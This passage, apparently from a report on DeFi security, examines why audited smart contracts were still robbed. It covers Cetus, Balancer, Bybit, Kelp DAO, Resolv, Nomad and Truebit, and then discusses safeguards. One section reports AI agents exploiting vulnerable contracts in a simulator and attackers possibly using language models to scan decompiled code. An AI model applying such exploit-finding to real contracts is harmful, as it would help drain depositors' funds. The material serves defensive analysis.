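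A third firm, Zellic, reviewed the protocol before the theft. Its engineers, Lee and Hwang, worked from 12 March to 8 April, and their report, *CetusProtocol* (2025), lists only three findings, all informational. The code was already in use on Sui at the time, according to Zellic's *Assessment Results*. The theft came 41 days after the date on the report. The check was in a library called integer-mate, which Zellic told Rekt it had not been hired to review.

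The published accounts don't establish whether the OtterSec and MoveBit audits covered the library. If they did, both firms missed the flaw in code they were supposed to review. If they didn't, three audits of Cetus left out arithmetic the exchange needed to calculate what its depositors owed.

The library whose flaw Cetus blamed for the theft, integer-mate, is in Cetus's own GitHub account, and Hacken's *[SUI] Full Math Library* names Cetus as its developer. Cetus's description of it as an "open-source library" makes it sound like someone else's code, but the exchange could have asked any of its auditors to include it in their review. Cetus also denied that an earlier audit had flagged the flaw, but it appears to have been referring to a different arithmetic finding, so the denial doesn't contradict Dedaub's account of the Aptos review.

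Cetus later admitted to The Block that it had relied too much on repeated reviews and on the number of developers who used its code. Wide use can be good evidence that code is sound when users check what they adopt. But if projects copy a library because others already use it, it may be widely used without anyone having reviewed it. According to Hacken, the integer-mate library became a de facto standard on Sui because it was early, and several exchanges reused it.

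Other projects had reused the code, including its flaw. After the theft, Verichains scanned the whole Sui blockchain and found the same function in three other projects (*Multiple Sui Projects Previously Exposed to Critical Math Bug*). All three had replaced it by the time Verichains published its results. Rekt reports that one of them had the faulty code but didn't use it. In September 2025 the library's maintainers withdrew another function that shifted numbers without a proper check. Hacken found no open-source protocol that used this second function, although some had copied it.

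Testing the function directly would easily have exposed the faulty limit. In the calculator version, the check wrongly accepts every number from 100,000 to 99,900,000, which is 99.8% of the numbers the calculator can hold. A tester who entered one random number and compared the result with the true answer would almost certainly have found the error. In the real function, the check gave the wrong answer for all but about one in nine quintillion of the possible inputs.

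Tests of the whole exchange were much less likely to reveal the error, because ordinary deposits produced numbers well below the limit, where the check worked correctly. No test had reached the state in which the check failed. That state was extremely rare in normal trading, but so common among all possible inputs to the function that even a crude random test could find the error.

### Obvious only afterward?

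Readers of a post-mortem know which line to look at, but the reviewers had to find it among thousands of others. Accounts written after a theft also leave out the suspicious code that turned out to be harmless, so it would be unfair to judge an auditor only by the line that mattered.

The choice of cases is also unfair to reviewers. Euler, Cetus and Balancer are well known because their reviewers failed, and successful reviews rarely get a post-mortem. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) lists 21 findings from a six-week review of Balancer's next version, and each of the three rated high severity could have let someone drain the vault. Brener and colleagues report that OpenZeppelin, by its own count, has found over 700 critical and high-severity flaws before launch.

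It is fairer to judge a miss by whether a reviewer applying a rule that people accepted before the theft would have found the flaw. In Euler's case, the reviewer would have. Euler's code already included the rule that every change to a balance must end with a check, and the donation function was the only one of its kind that broke it. Stephens reports that an automated search for functions without the check flags only donateToReserves in that contract. But Stephens's firm sells the tool and designed this search after the flaw was known. Before the theft, a reviewer would have had to choose this rule from many plausible ones, some of which would have produced false alarms.

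Balancer's auditors in 2021 have a stronger case that the danger was clear only in hindsight. Trail of Bits says that the industry then saw little danger in rounding, because the largest thefts of that year involved stolen keys, faulty permissions and compromised websites. The firm took rounding more seriously than most and reported a similar problem in Uniswap, another exchange, the same year. Even so, it rated the arithmetic in Balancer's linear pools as "moderate". It would now give the lower rating of "weak" to any code without a thorough plan for rounding.

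That defence is much weaker for the later years. In 2023 an attacker used a rounding flaw to drain the lending protocol Hundred Finance, and Trail of Bits released a free tool for checking the direction of rounding. The same flaw led to one of the largest thefts of 2024, from Sonne Finance. In April 2025, about six months before the Balancer theft, Certora wrote that small rounding mistakes had cost DeFi more than $100 million in recent years. By then the firms that had reviewed Balancer knew that such errors could be ruinous, and Balancer's pools were still running the code from 2021. No published account mentions anyone regrading the "undetermined" finding.

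The excuse that a flaw is obvious only in hindsight is weakest for Cetus. OtterSec had already identified the dangerous operation in the Aptos version, and the new function existed only to make that operation safe. A developer or auditor didn't need to foresee an attack to test whether its size check rejected numbers that were too large.

The benefit a client can expect from more review depends on the kind of flaw. A direct test of every function would probably have exposed the Cetus error, and a list of balance-changing functions would have exposed Euler's missing check. Neither method can determine whether a known imperfection is dangerous, which is what someone had to decide in Balancer's case. Trail of Bits' 2024 review of v3 again left two of its 21 findings with an undetermined severity.

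## How is money lost when the audited code works as written?

A smart contract can check whether an instruction carries the right signature, but not whether the signer understood the instruction, whether a thief was using the key, or whether the information behind the instruction was true. Bonuccelli points out in *Beyond the Audit*, an article for Dedaub, that even a thoroughly audited contract will execute a valid transaction from an authorised key, whoever controls that key. Several of the largest recent thefts worked this way. Most of them fell outside the scope of the audit, as did 46 of the 68 hacks of audited projects in early 2026.

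### Signers who approved the wrong thing

The exchange Bybit lost about $1.4 billion in February 2025, although its multisig wallet worked correctly and no one stole the signers' keys. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), an account of a later theft, attributes the loss to a North Korean group's attack on Safe{Wallet}, the software Bybit's staff used to view and approve transfers. The attackers had altered the Safe{Wallet} website so that it showed the signers a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

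A signature proves that a key was used to sign a particular string of data. Signers can't easily read that data, so they rely on an on-screen description of it. An audit of the multisig contract would normally cover how the contract counts signatures, but not the website that shows signers what they are approving.

Drift Protocol, a futures exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost $285 million at the start of April 2026, also through valid signatures. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could exercise its administrative powers. According to Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*, the attackers compromised devices and obtained two members' signatures in advance. Solana transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but an optional feature keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so the attackers could wait to use the signatures.

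On 27 March, Drift moved the council to a configuration with no timelock. The attackers then took over the council's powers and, according to Gattermayer and colleagues, controlled which collateral the exchange accepted and how it was priced. An auditor could have reported that two signatures were enough to take over the exchange, but could not have learned from the code that two members had already given theirs to the attackers.

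### The servers behind a bridge

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents deposits of ether. Its bridge released rsETH on Ethereum when it received a message that someone had locked the same amount on another blockchain. One blockchain can't read another's records, so the bridge relied on a verifier, a service that monitors the other blockchain and signs a statement that the message is true. LayerZero, which designed the messaging system, also ran the verifier.

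The attackers tricked a LayerZero developer on 6 March 2026 and used the developer's access to reach the servers that supplied the verifier with data from the other blockchain. They altered two of these servers to send false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. On 18 April they flooded the outside servers that the verifier also used, leaving it with only the altered ones. The verifier then signed a message about a deposit that did not exist, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

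LayerZero found no evidence that anyone had stolen the verifier's signing keys. The verifier signed a false statement because the servers supplied false data, so storing the keys more securely would have made no difference. The contract also worked as its developers intended, since it required one signature from one named verifier and received it.

A second, independent verifier would probably have rejected the message, unless the attackers had compromised it too. Kelp and LayerZero disagree about why there was only one. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, called the loss a direct consequence of Kelp's configuration. Kelp replied that LayerZero had shipped the single-verifier setup as its default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026).

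The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* reports that LayerZero later apologised for letting its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. But in its full report in May, LayerZero added that Kelp had previously required two verifiers and had reduced the number to one. Kelp says LayerZero approved the configuration, according to The Defiant's article on the May report.

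Whether the reviewers should have caught the weakness depends on when Kelp chose the setting. OpenZeppelin says Kelp chose it at launch and never revisited it. If so, a review of the launch settings would have found the weakness. LayerZero's report instead describes a change to the setting, but doesn't date it. If that account is right, an auditor who checked before the change would have seen two verifiers and had no reason to object.

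The compromised servers were private, but the number of verifiers was recorded on the blockchain, where an auditor could look it up. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) notes that Kelp had its contracts audited but that no audit's scope included this setting.

### One key that could create any amount

Resolv issued USR, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. When a user deposited money, a service on Resolv's servers set the number of tokens the user should receive and signed that number with a private key. The contract checked the signature and created that many tokens.

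Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, drawing on Resolv's own post-mortem, traces the theft to another project where a Resolv contractor had once worked. Attackers compromised that project and obtained a credential for the contractor's GitHub account. They used it to enter Resolv's code repositories, where they extracted credentials for the company's cloud systems. After several failed attempts, they gained permission to sign with the key that authorised new tokens.

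On 22 March 2026, attackers created 80 million of Resolv's USR tokens against deposits of $100,000 to $300,000, depending on the report. They sold the tokens for $23 million to $25 million, and USR fell to a few cents. Resolv had commissioned 18 audits and offered a $500,000 bug bounty.

Halborn says the compromised infrastructure was outside the scope of all 18 audits. It also says the contract should have compared each request with current prices before creating tokens. According to Rekt, the contract did not limit how many tokens the key could authorise.

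The missing limit makes Resolv harder to excuse than Bybit. Code auditors couldn't have known that a contractor's credential would leak, but anyone reading the contract could see what a thief could do with the key. The credit-rating firm Credora, quoted in DL News' *Resolv’s $23m hack highlights DeFi risk management struggle*, says none of the auditors identified the problem. An auditor who accepts the client's assurance that a key is safe has no reason to ask how much the contract should let the key's holder do. Gattermayer and colleagues count the case as out of scope because the attackers got in through GitHub and the cloud, but an auditor could have recommended the limit from the code alone.

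### Websites and compilers

Most people use a protocol through its website, which prepares the transactions they sign. An attacker who changes the website can therefore rob users without attacking the contracts. Gattermayer and colleagues found such a case at Polymarket, a betting market, where the attack came through another company's script on the site.

Compilers can introduce flaws before a contract is launched. Auditors mostly read source code, which a compiler translates into the instructions that the blockchain runs. Several pools on the exchange Curve were written in a language called Vyper, and their source code included a lock against reentrancy, the type of flaw that ruined The DAO. Some versions of the Vyper compiler translated the lock incorrectly, so one function could be called while another was still running. In July 2023 thieves used this flaw to take tens of millions of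 dollars.

An auditor who read those pools' source code would have seen a lock in the right place. To find the flaw, someone had to test the compiled contract or examine the compiler, and each project could reasonably assume that somebody else had done so.

The software that executes contracts can fail too. In October 2026 the blockchain Initia halted after an attacker created tokens with no assets behind them. EconoTimes' *Initia Ties $2.7 Million Exploit to MoveVM Script-Cache Flaw* (2026) reports that Initia blamed its virtual machine, the program that runs every contract on the network. Auditors reviewing a contract on Initia would have had to assume that this program worked.

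### THEO

People can be quick to classify a theft before they know its cause, as happened with THEO, a token issued by the blockchain project Autheo. On 13 October 2026 someone created 19 million unauthorised THEO on the Base blockchain, and the price fell 92% within a day. The seller reportedly received about $1.76 million. *Audited three times, exploited anyway* (Chowdhary, 2026) names Halborn, CertiK and Avelar Labs as the project's auditors.

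The suspected source of the loss was the bridge that Autheo had built with Hyperlane software to move THEO between blockchains. By mid-October nobody had established whether the fault was in Autheo's own setup, in the shared software or somewhere else. Chowdhary nevertheless treats the case as a problem of audit scope. It may be one, depending on the cause and on what the three firms had agreed to examine. Until both are known, the case shows only that a project with three named auditors was robbed.

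### Who is to blame for the word "audited"?

Auditors argue that they did the job they were paid for and that the public misunderstood what "audited" means. OpenZeppelin complains that the industry has treated the word as a synonym for "secure", and lists what a code audit typically leaves out, including the configuration of outside services and the servers a protocol depends on. Audit reports do contain warnings about such limits. For example, ChainSecurity includes its standard warning in a review of a trading contract for the exchange Velodrome. It also describes two risks that come from the parties the contract relies on, and asks users to consider them carefully.

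Critics reply that projects present audits as evidence that the whole business is sound, and that auditors benefit from this. Just before the warning, the same ChainSecurity review says that the code "provides a high level of security". A project can quote the praise and leave out the warning. Neodyme's *Security Audit*, a review of Drift's code, calls the small number of real findings "a testament to the Drift team’s security practices". That may have been a fair assessment of the programmers, but a depositor could easily take it as a comment on how Drift protected its administrative powers.

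Autheo had made this mistake about another project. In its article on the Drift theft, it wrote that Trail of Bits in 2022 and a firm called ClawSecure in February 2026 had audited Drift "and cleared it". But Trail of Bits' *Drift Protocol* (2022) lists 20 issues found in a six-week review, including one of medium severity and four whose severity the firm could not determine. One of the 20 was inadequate testing. The review was also more than three years old at the time of the theft.

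Auditors know that their names help sell a project, and Sherlock's pricing guide treats a top firm's certificate as a selling point. After the Beanstalk and Cetus thefts, auditors explained publicly that they had not reviewed the exploited code, but depositors would have needed to know this before they put their money in.

The auditors' defence is convincing for the altered website at Bybit and the compromised servers at LayerZero, which a code reviewer could not have inspected. It is less convincing for Resolv's unlimited key or Kelp's single verifier, because both weaknesses were visible in public code or settings. A narrow scope only partly excuses an auditor who helped the client set it. The firms making this defence also stand to gain from it, as OpenZeppelin and Runtime Verification both follow their accounts of Kelp with an offer of broader services.

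More precise labels would settle some of these disputes. Gattermayer and colleagues want every report to name the deployed contracts, the exclusions, the privileged roles and the outside systems the code relies on. A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-7512, would record on the blockchain which deployed contract an audit covers and when the audit took place. Wallets or websites could then use the record to show users whether a contract had been reviewed, but not who held the keys.

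### Reviews that look beyond the code

Some reviewers now examine the rest of the system. Runtime Verification proposes listing everyone and everything a protocol trusts, then working out what happens if each one fails. For Kelp's bridge, the list would have included the verifier, and the analysis would have shown that one false statement from it could release all the money the bridge held. Reviewers using this method don't need to predict how an attacker would get in. But the firm sells this kind of modelling and worked through the example after the theft.

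The Security Alliance, a nonprofit known as SEAL, has created a certification for how projects run their operations. It covers six areas: multisigs, treasury management, incident response, website domains, development and cloud systems, and staff accounts. The alliance's *Starting Auditor Accreditations and Protocol Assessments* says that more than 25 protocols took part in trials and that 20 firms have begun qualifying as assessors. The alliance supervises each firm's first assessment. A project passes only if it meets every requirement in the agreed scope.

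Some of these requirements address the failures described above. The multisig section covers how signers verify a transaction, which was the weak point at Bybit, and the development section covers the kind of systems through which attackers reached Resolv's key. Kelp is a more difficult case, because the break-in happened at a supplier, LayerZero. LayerZero already required staff to log in with a second factor and ran software to detect intruders on the developer's computer, but the attackers got past both. It removed administrator-level access from developers' credentials only after the theft, so an assessor would have had to judge whether developers had too much access, as well as check whether the usual protections existed.

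Users could also misread the certificate in the same way as an audit. Hacken's *What Is SEAL Certification?* explains that a project can choose which of the six areas to include, and that assessors check documents, records and interviews without trying to break in. It states that certification doesn't mean a protocol is free from security issues. A project certified only for treasury management could advertise itself as "SEAL certified", and users would have to read the scope to learn what that covers.

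No published outcome data show that certified projects lose less money. Patka announced that formal certification would begin in early 2026, so there has been little time to collect any. A fair test would also face the selection problem that affects comparisons of audited and unaudited projects.

Bonuccelli sees a possible early sign that operations are improving. In a sample of 135 thefts from Rekt's archive, stolen keys, phishing and similar failures accounted for 77% of losses in 2025 but 33.9% in the first eight months of 2026. This sample is separate from the 135 incidents that Gattermayer and colleagues studied. An AI system classified the thefts, and Dedaub sells SEAL assessments.

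The 2026 figure depends heavily on how the AI system classified one or two thefts. It amounts to about $420 million in operational losses, but Kelp DAO and Drift together lost $577 million, so if both are in the sample, at least one must be in another category. Moving one of them into the operational group would raise that group's share of the 2026 losses to about 57% and remove much of the apparent improvement.

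Resolv is a small test of wider reviews, because two outside firms had assessed more than its code. Credora had given USR a junk rating. Steakhouse Financial, which Resolv had hired as its risk manager, published a report five days before the theft. It described the risk that materialised but concluded that Resolv "demonstrates institutional rigor". Four Pillars suggests that this verdict may have encouraged other fund managers to invest more in Resolv's tokens. Both firms had examined the relevant risk but disagreed about how serious it was. Credora's warning looks better in hindsight, but its value as a predictor depends on how many other tokens it rated as junk have not suffered a theft.

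## How does a sound audit go out of date?

An audit describes one version of a contract on one date. The developers can change the code the following week, or leave it running for years after they stop maintaining it. Even if the code doesn't change, attackers may get better at finding its flaws, and the cryptography it relies on may prove weaker than its designers thought.

### Nomad

The Nomad bridge lost $190 million in August 2022, about two months after an audit by the firm Quantstamp. Quantstamp says, and Tong repeats, that the developers introduced the faulty code after the audit had begun.

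A contract called Replica controlled when Nomad's bridge paid out. One of its functions recorded which messages came with a valid proof, another checked that record, and a third carried out the message. In August the live version carried out messages that nobody had proven, so thieves could withdraw money that nobody had deposited. Most of their transactions were a single call to the third function.

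Tong found that only 18.6% of the Replica contract's live code matched the audited version. All three functions had changed substantially. At Stargate, another bridge, the audits covered essentially all of the live code except one simple add-on contract.

Quantstamp had an interest in saying that the flaw came after its audit, but the comparison supports its account. The comparison doesn't show whether Nomad offered Quantstamp the new version to review, or whether Quantstamp would have found the flaw. By August, though, the deployed contract was largely different from the one described in the audit report.

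### Matching audits to live code

Tong made the comparison with the Audit Coverage Tracker, a public tool from Zellic that marks the differences between the live code of large DeFi protocols and the audited version. Tong argues that the tool could have exposed Nomad's flaw months before the theft, although the theft came only about two months after the audit. A researcher would also have had to recognise the flaw among many changes. Tong thinks this likely because people identified the flaw soon after the theft, but by then they knew there was one to find.

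The percentage of a contract's code that an audit covered is only a rough guide to its risk. One wrong limit was enough for the Cetus theft, so a contract that is 99% audited could still fail in the other 1%. A contract can differ from its audited version in ways that don't matter. Tong doesn't say how many protocols with low coverage never lost any money, so nobody can calculate how often a low-coverage warning like Nomad's would have been a false alarm.

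Thieves can read the tracker too, and Tong notes that they like to start with code that nobody has reviewed. But a thief could make the same comparison without the tracker if the source code and the audited version are both public. Depositors are much less likely to make it themselves, so they probably gain more from the tracker than thieves do.

The draft standard ERC-7512 would make part of this work unnecessary by linking an audit directly to a deployed contract instead of to a commit in the developers' files.

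Proxies complicate this, because an upgrade replaces the logic contract but leaves the proxy's address the same. A wallet that looked up only the proxy could show an old audit for new code. To avoid this, it would have to look up the logic contract that the proxy currently uses, which would have no record until someone audited it. Used this way, the standard would have warned users about an upgrade like Nomad's, but it would not warn them when the code stays the same and the risks around it change.

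### Almost five years without a theft

In January 2026, a thief exploited a flaw in Truebit, a service for checking computations done outside the blockchain. The flaw had apparently been there since the service started in April 2021. The security firm Cantina points out that people often treat such a long period of operation as a sign of safety, because they assume someone would have found any flaw by now.

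Truebit's contract sold a token, TRU, at a price that rose with the number in existence, and bought tokens back at a lower price. It calculated the sale price by dividing one number by another. For an extremely large order, a sum in that calculation became too big for the space available, lost its leading digits and came out far too small, as in the calculator example for Cetus. The price then rounded down to zero. The developers had used overflow-checked functions for the other steps but not for this addition, and their old version of the Solidity language didn't check for overflow automatically.

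On 8 January 2026 the thief obtained tokens for nothing and sold them back to the contract for 8,535 ether. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, values the theft at $26.2 million, while The Record puts it at $26.44 million. Cantina estimates that the attack cost less than $40 to carry out.

Cantina found no public audit of these contracts, so Truebit isn't an example of an audit that went out of date. It does show that a long record of safety can be weak evidence that a contract is secure. Truebit had never published the source code of the contract that failed, so outside researchers couldn't read it and report the flaw. They could have used a decompiler to turn the compiled program back into readable code, as Cantina did after the theft, but few people do that for free.

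According to Rekt's *Truebit*, a public warning about Truebit in 2021 concerned the gap between the prices at which the contract sold and bought back tokens. That warning wouldn't have led the developers to the faulty addition. The contracts were upgradeable, so the developers could have repaired the flaw at any time.

### Retired products that still hold money

If a smart contract has no shutdown function, its developers can't withdraw it, and it keeps accepting instructions after the website has closed and the staff have moved on. In October 2025 a thief took $1.8 million from Abracadabra, a lending protocol, through contracts that its developers had labelled as deprecated but, as Rekt puts it, "never actually turned off". In June 2026 thieves twice robbed Aztec Connect, another abandoned system.

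Rekt describes the Abracadabra and Truebit hacks as part of a wave of thefts from old code. It also lists thefts of $9 million from an exchange pool run by Yearn, $2.7 million from old Aevo vaults and about $2 million from Rari Capital, all in the last weeks of 2025.

The cases on the list have less in common than Rekt suggests. Rari had stopped operating, but Rekt attributes its loss to a takeover of its multisig, not to a flaw in forgotten code. Balancer, which accounts for most of the money, was an active protocol that several firms had reviewed. The list also includes no thefts from new code, so it can't show that old contracts had become more dangerous than new ones.

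Landsman and colleagues found the opposite pattern in projects launched up to January 2025, where most hacks came soon after launch. Thieves may have robbed the weakest projects first, leaving the more secure ones to survive, so the finding doesn't show that code becomes safer with age. It also doesn't rule out a later rise in thefts from old code if searching for flaws became easier after 2025.

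### The warning about BN254

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, has the opposite problem to Nomad, because nobody can change its contracts. A user deposits ether and later withdraws it to a new address by submitting a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user made one of the deposits without revealing which one. The proofs rely on an elliptic curve called BN254, and they can be trusted only as long as certain mathematical problems on that curve are too hard for anyone to solve.

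On 6 December 2026, researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers" (quoted in CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit*, 2026). They advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money calmly over the coming weeks.

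The advisory also mentions two other privacy tools, RAILGUN and Privacy Pools, as well as bridges and other applications that use BN254 proofs. Some of these can upgrade to another system. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation said Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

Molly White, who publicly chronicles failures in the industry, points out that the advisory doesn't explain what the weakness is or what an attack would cost. CoinLab found no report of an actual attack. In a separate post, which White quotes, Drake saw a "material chance" that someone could drain Tornado Cash with a single forged proof. Readers couldn't check that judgement when the warning appeared.

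Estimates of Tornado Cash's holdings at the time ranged from $444 million to $491 million. Users withdrew about 5,150 ether in the first three hours, less than 2% of the total, according to CoinLab. Users who don't hear of the warning, or who have lost the secret note needed to withdraw, remain at risk.

At least one auditor, Zellic, had already noticed that BN254 was weakening. *BN254 security level*, a passage in its report on a project called Singularity, says that better mathematical methods had lowered the curve's estimated strength from 128 bits to about 102. Each bit doubles the work an attacker must do, so losing 26 bits made an attack about 67 million times easier. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need roughly 160,000 years to complete 2¹⁰² steps. Zellic reasonably concluded that the project was not directly at risk, but added that further research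 might weaken the curve again.

If practical attacks are now within reach, as Drake believes, the weakness must be much greater than Zellic's estimate implied. An auditor could have read every line of Tornado Cash correctly without foreseeing this. But a reviewer can still write down the assumption, its current strength and the kind of news that should prompt the client to look again, as Zellic's note shows.

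### Are thieves using AI to search old code?

The published evidence mostly shows that AI could make old contracts easier to rob, though security firms believe it already has. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that Chainalysis counted at least $36.7 million in thefts over about six months from contracts with unpublished source code. Chainalysis argues that language models can now search decompiled code across thousands of contracts and rank the most profitable targets.

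AI's role in these measured losses is an inference. Truebit accounts for 71% of the total. The rest comes from three or four smaller thefts, depending on whether one counts the four exploits in BeInCrypto or the five protocols in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*. BeInCrypto describes a surge but gives no total for an earlier period, and a single large theft can't establish a trend.

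Chainalysis has evidence that the Truebit thief was searching systematically for vulnerable contracts. The same address had taken 5 ether from another protocol, Sparkle, twelve days earlier. The thief may have used AI to search, but a patient person with a decompiler could also have found both targets.

Other firms infer the use of AI from the pattern of attacks. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told DL News that attackers were making identical attempts on many contracts at once, which he called consistent with automation by scripts or AI agents. But an ordinary script can do this without a language model. Gabi Urrutia of Halborn thought AI had likely assisted the Truebit hack, though DL News said nobody had confirmed this. Both work for firms that sell protection against such attacks.

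In tests the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025, its AI agents exploited 63% of 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025, according to DL News. Agents can exploit flaws in older code, but every contract in that test was known to be vulnerable. Anthropic also gave two models, its own Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws and, in a simulator, produced attacks worth $3,694. The GPT-5 run cost $3,476, so the profit would have been $218.

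The low price of the search, about $1.22 per contract, matters more than the small profit. With two flaws in every 2,849 contracts, an attacker breaks even if each flaw yields an average of about $1,740. At the same rate of success, a person whose time cost $1,000 per contract would need about $1.4 million per flaw. Cheap search can therefore make it worthwhile to attack contracts that thieves used to ignore, whatever the age of the code. The two models date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable, so the test probably understates what attackers could do by late 2026.

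Easier search also weakens the case for keeping source code secret. If an attacker can decompile thousands of contracts and have a model read them, secrecy mainly hinders volunteers who would report a flaw. BeInCrypto also reports that several of the robbed protocols had excluded their unpublished contracts from their bug bounties, so a researcher who found a flaw in one might not have been paid.

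### When is another review worth its cost?

Urrutia concludes that "'audited once' is no longer a serious security model". Cantina, which also sells audits, recommends repeated independent reviews. The 2026 dataset gives this some support, since most in-scope thefts came long after the closest relevant audit. But a second audit costs about as much as the first if the auditors read everything again, and it may find nothing.

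Whether a review pays for itself depends on how much money the contract holds. Suppose a review costs $50,000, the chance that thieves will exploit a remaining flaw within a year is 0.5%, and the review has a 40% chance of finding that flaw in time. The review then reduces the expected loss by 0.2% of the money in the contract, so the contract must hold at least $25 million for the review to cover its cost. If better tools made attacks four times as likely, that threshold would fall to about $6 million. Under the original assumptions, a $500 automated scan with only a 20% chance of finding the flaw would cover its cost if the contract held at least $500,000.

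These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Based on them, a yearly manual audit seems worthwhile for a large protocol but not for a small one, while cheap automated checks could be worthwhile for nearly all protocols if they work well enough. The calculation also leaves out who pays. A project that has stopped earning fees has little reason to spend $50,000 to protect its remaining depositors, even if they have more than that to lose.

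Another review helps only if the developers act on it, and any repair can add a new flaw, as happened at Euler and Cetus. Suppose a known flaw has a 1% chance of ever leading to a theft, and a rushed upgrade has a 2% chance of leading to an equally large one. The project is then safer if it leaves the code alone. Reviewing the repair reduces the risk, provided the reviewers read it together with the old code it affects.

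The same difficulty makes it hard to say whether contracts should be upgradeable. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, which rules out a faulty upgrade like Nomad's but also any move off BN254. An upgradeable contract lets its developers respond to problems with their code or their cryptography, but depositors have to trust every future version, including those that no auditor has read.

A project could agree with its auditors on the events that would reopen the review, such as a change to the code, a new type of pool, a theft from a similar protocol or a warning about the cryptography. A fixed yearly schedule would have suited few of these cases. Nomad needed a review when its code changed in the weeks between an audit and a theft. Balancer needed one in 2021, when its developers added new kinds of pool that relied on old arithmetic, and another after rounding errors had ruined other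 protocols. Someone would still have to watch for such events, and an abandoned project may have nobody left to do so. It may be safer for such a project to return the deposits while its developers can still reach their owners.

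## What limits the damage once a flaw has got through?

Some safeguards can limit losses even when every auditor has missed the flaw. Caps on deposits and withdrawals restrict how much a thief can take, monitoring and emergency pauses can interrupt a theft, and the operators of some blockchains can freeze stolen funds or reverse the theft. Most of these safeguards let somebody stop other people's transactions, which contradicts the promise that nobody controls the system.

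### Limits on deposits and withdrawals

A deposit cap limits how much money a protocol holds, and therefore the most it can lose. A withdrawal limit restricts how much can leave in a given period. Suppose a bridge holds $300 million and releases at most $5 million an hour. If a thief forges a message and staff stop the bridge two hours later, the loss is about $10 million. Without the limit, the thief could take everything at once. Developers can set a withdrawal limit without predicting how a thief will get in, so one could have reduced the loss at Kelp DAO, where the fault lay in compromised servers, as well as losses from faulty code.

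A withdrawal limit has to cover all users together, because a thief can open any number of accounts. It also delays honest users. Withdrawing $20 million from that bridge would take at least four hours, and in a panic depositors would compete for the same hourly allowance. A deposit cap turns away customers and their fees. Limits can also have flaws, like the gap that let an attacker exceed Venus's cap on collateral.

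### Noticing a theft in time

An emergency pause is a function that lets authorized people stop some or all of a protocol's activity. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of 183 victims had one. Of those, 51 paused within 48 hours of the start of the attack, but only one did so within the first hour. Another 24 took between one and six hours, and 26 took longer. The researchers relied on public announcements, so they may have missed some pauses.

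A late pause can save only what the thief has not yet taken, and no pause can interrupt a theft that happens in a single transaction. But defenders often had some warning. Many attackers write a smart contract to carry out the attack, and anyone can see it once it is on the blockchain. In 103 attacks (56%), the attacker deployed this contract in one transaction and first used it in a later one.

For attacks on a protocol's design, the gap averaged about one hour, with a spread of 4.1 hours. The spread is much larger than the average, which suggests that a few long gaps raised the average and that most were much shorter. The longest gap in the study, before an attack on Formation.Fi, was about 25 days.

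To use this time, a defender has to recognise a new contract as dangerous. Zhou and colleagues compared the compiled code of attack contracts with code from earlier attacks. They highlight 23 contracts that this method could have flagged as exact copies, but no exact matches remain when each incident contributes only one contract. With a threshold of 80% similarity, the method could have flagged 18 incidents. The test used only contracts from known incidents, so it doesn't show how many harmless contracts the method would also flag.

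Attackers can remove the warning by preparing and carrying out the attack in a single transaction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that attackers often didn't do this because nobody had a tool that could react in time. At least 18 attacks involved a private channel that can hide transactions from the public until they take effect, but in six of these the channel's users appear to have been other traders seeking a profit from the attack. The data end in April 2022, and attackers may since have responded to better monitoring by leaving less time between preparation and attack.

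Defenders have reacted faster in some later cases. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 well-documented interventions. Small groups of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, committees with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. These times can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert and include only cases in which somebody intervened. Interventions that stopped a whole protocol or blockchain contained a median of only 10% of the loss, while narrower ones, aimed at one function or account, contained a median of 25.8%.

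The Balancer theft of November 2025 shows how much depends on having a pause function that still works. According to Rekt, automated controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and every newer pool that Balancer could pause was frozen a minute later. Older pools of a similar type could not be paused because their pause function had already expired. It was designed to expire after a fixed time so that nobody could interfere with the pools afterward. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports that all the emergency measures together protected or recovered 38% of the total.

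A newer kind of safeguard acts before a transaction takes effect. The blockchain Linea added one, the Credible Layer, in January 2026. A protocol's developers write down invariants, and the operator that orders transactions simulates each transaction and drops any that would break an invariant. Unlike a pause, this can stop a theft that needs only one transaction. But it protects only the properties someone thought to write down, the same weakness that undermined Certora's proofs for Balancer. It also relies on the operator to enforce the rules.

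### Freezing and reversing transactions

Validators are the operators whose computers process a blockchain's transactions. If enough of them agree, they can ignore a thief's transactions or restart the network from an earlier state.

After $223 million was stolen from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, validators on the Sui blockchain froze the $162 million that was still there, in two accounts. The thief had already moved about $61 million to Ethereum, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*.

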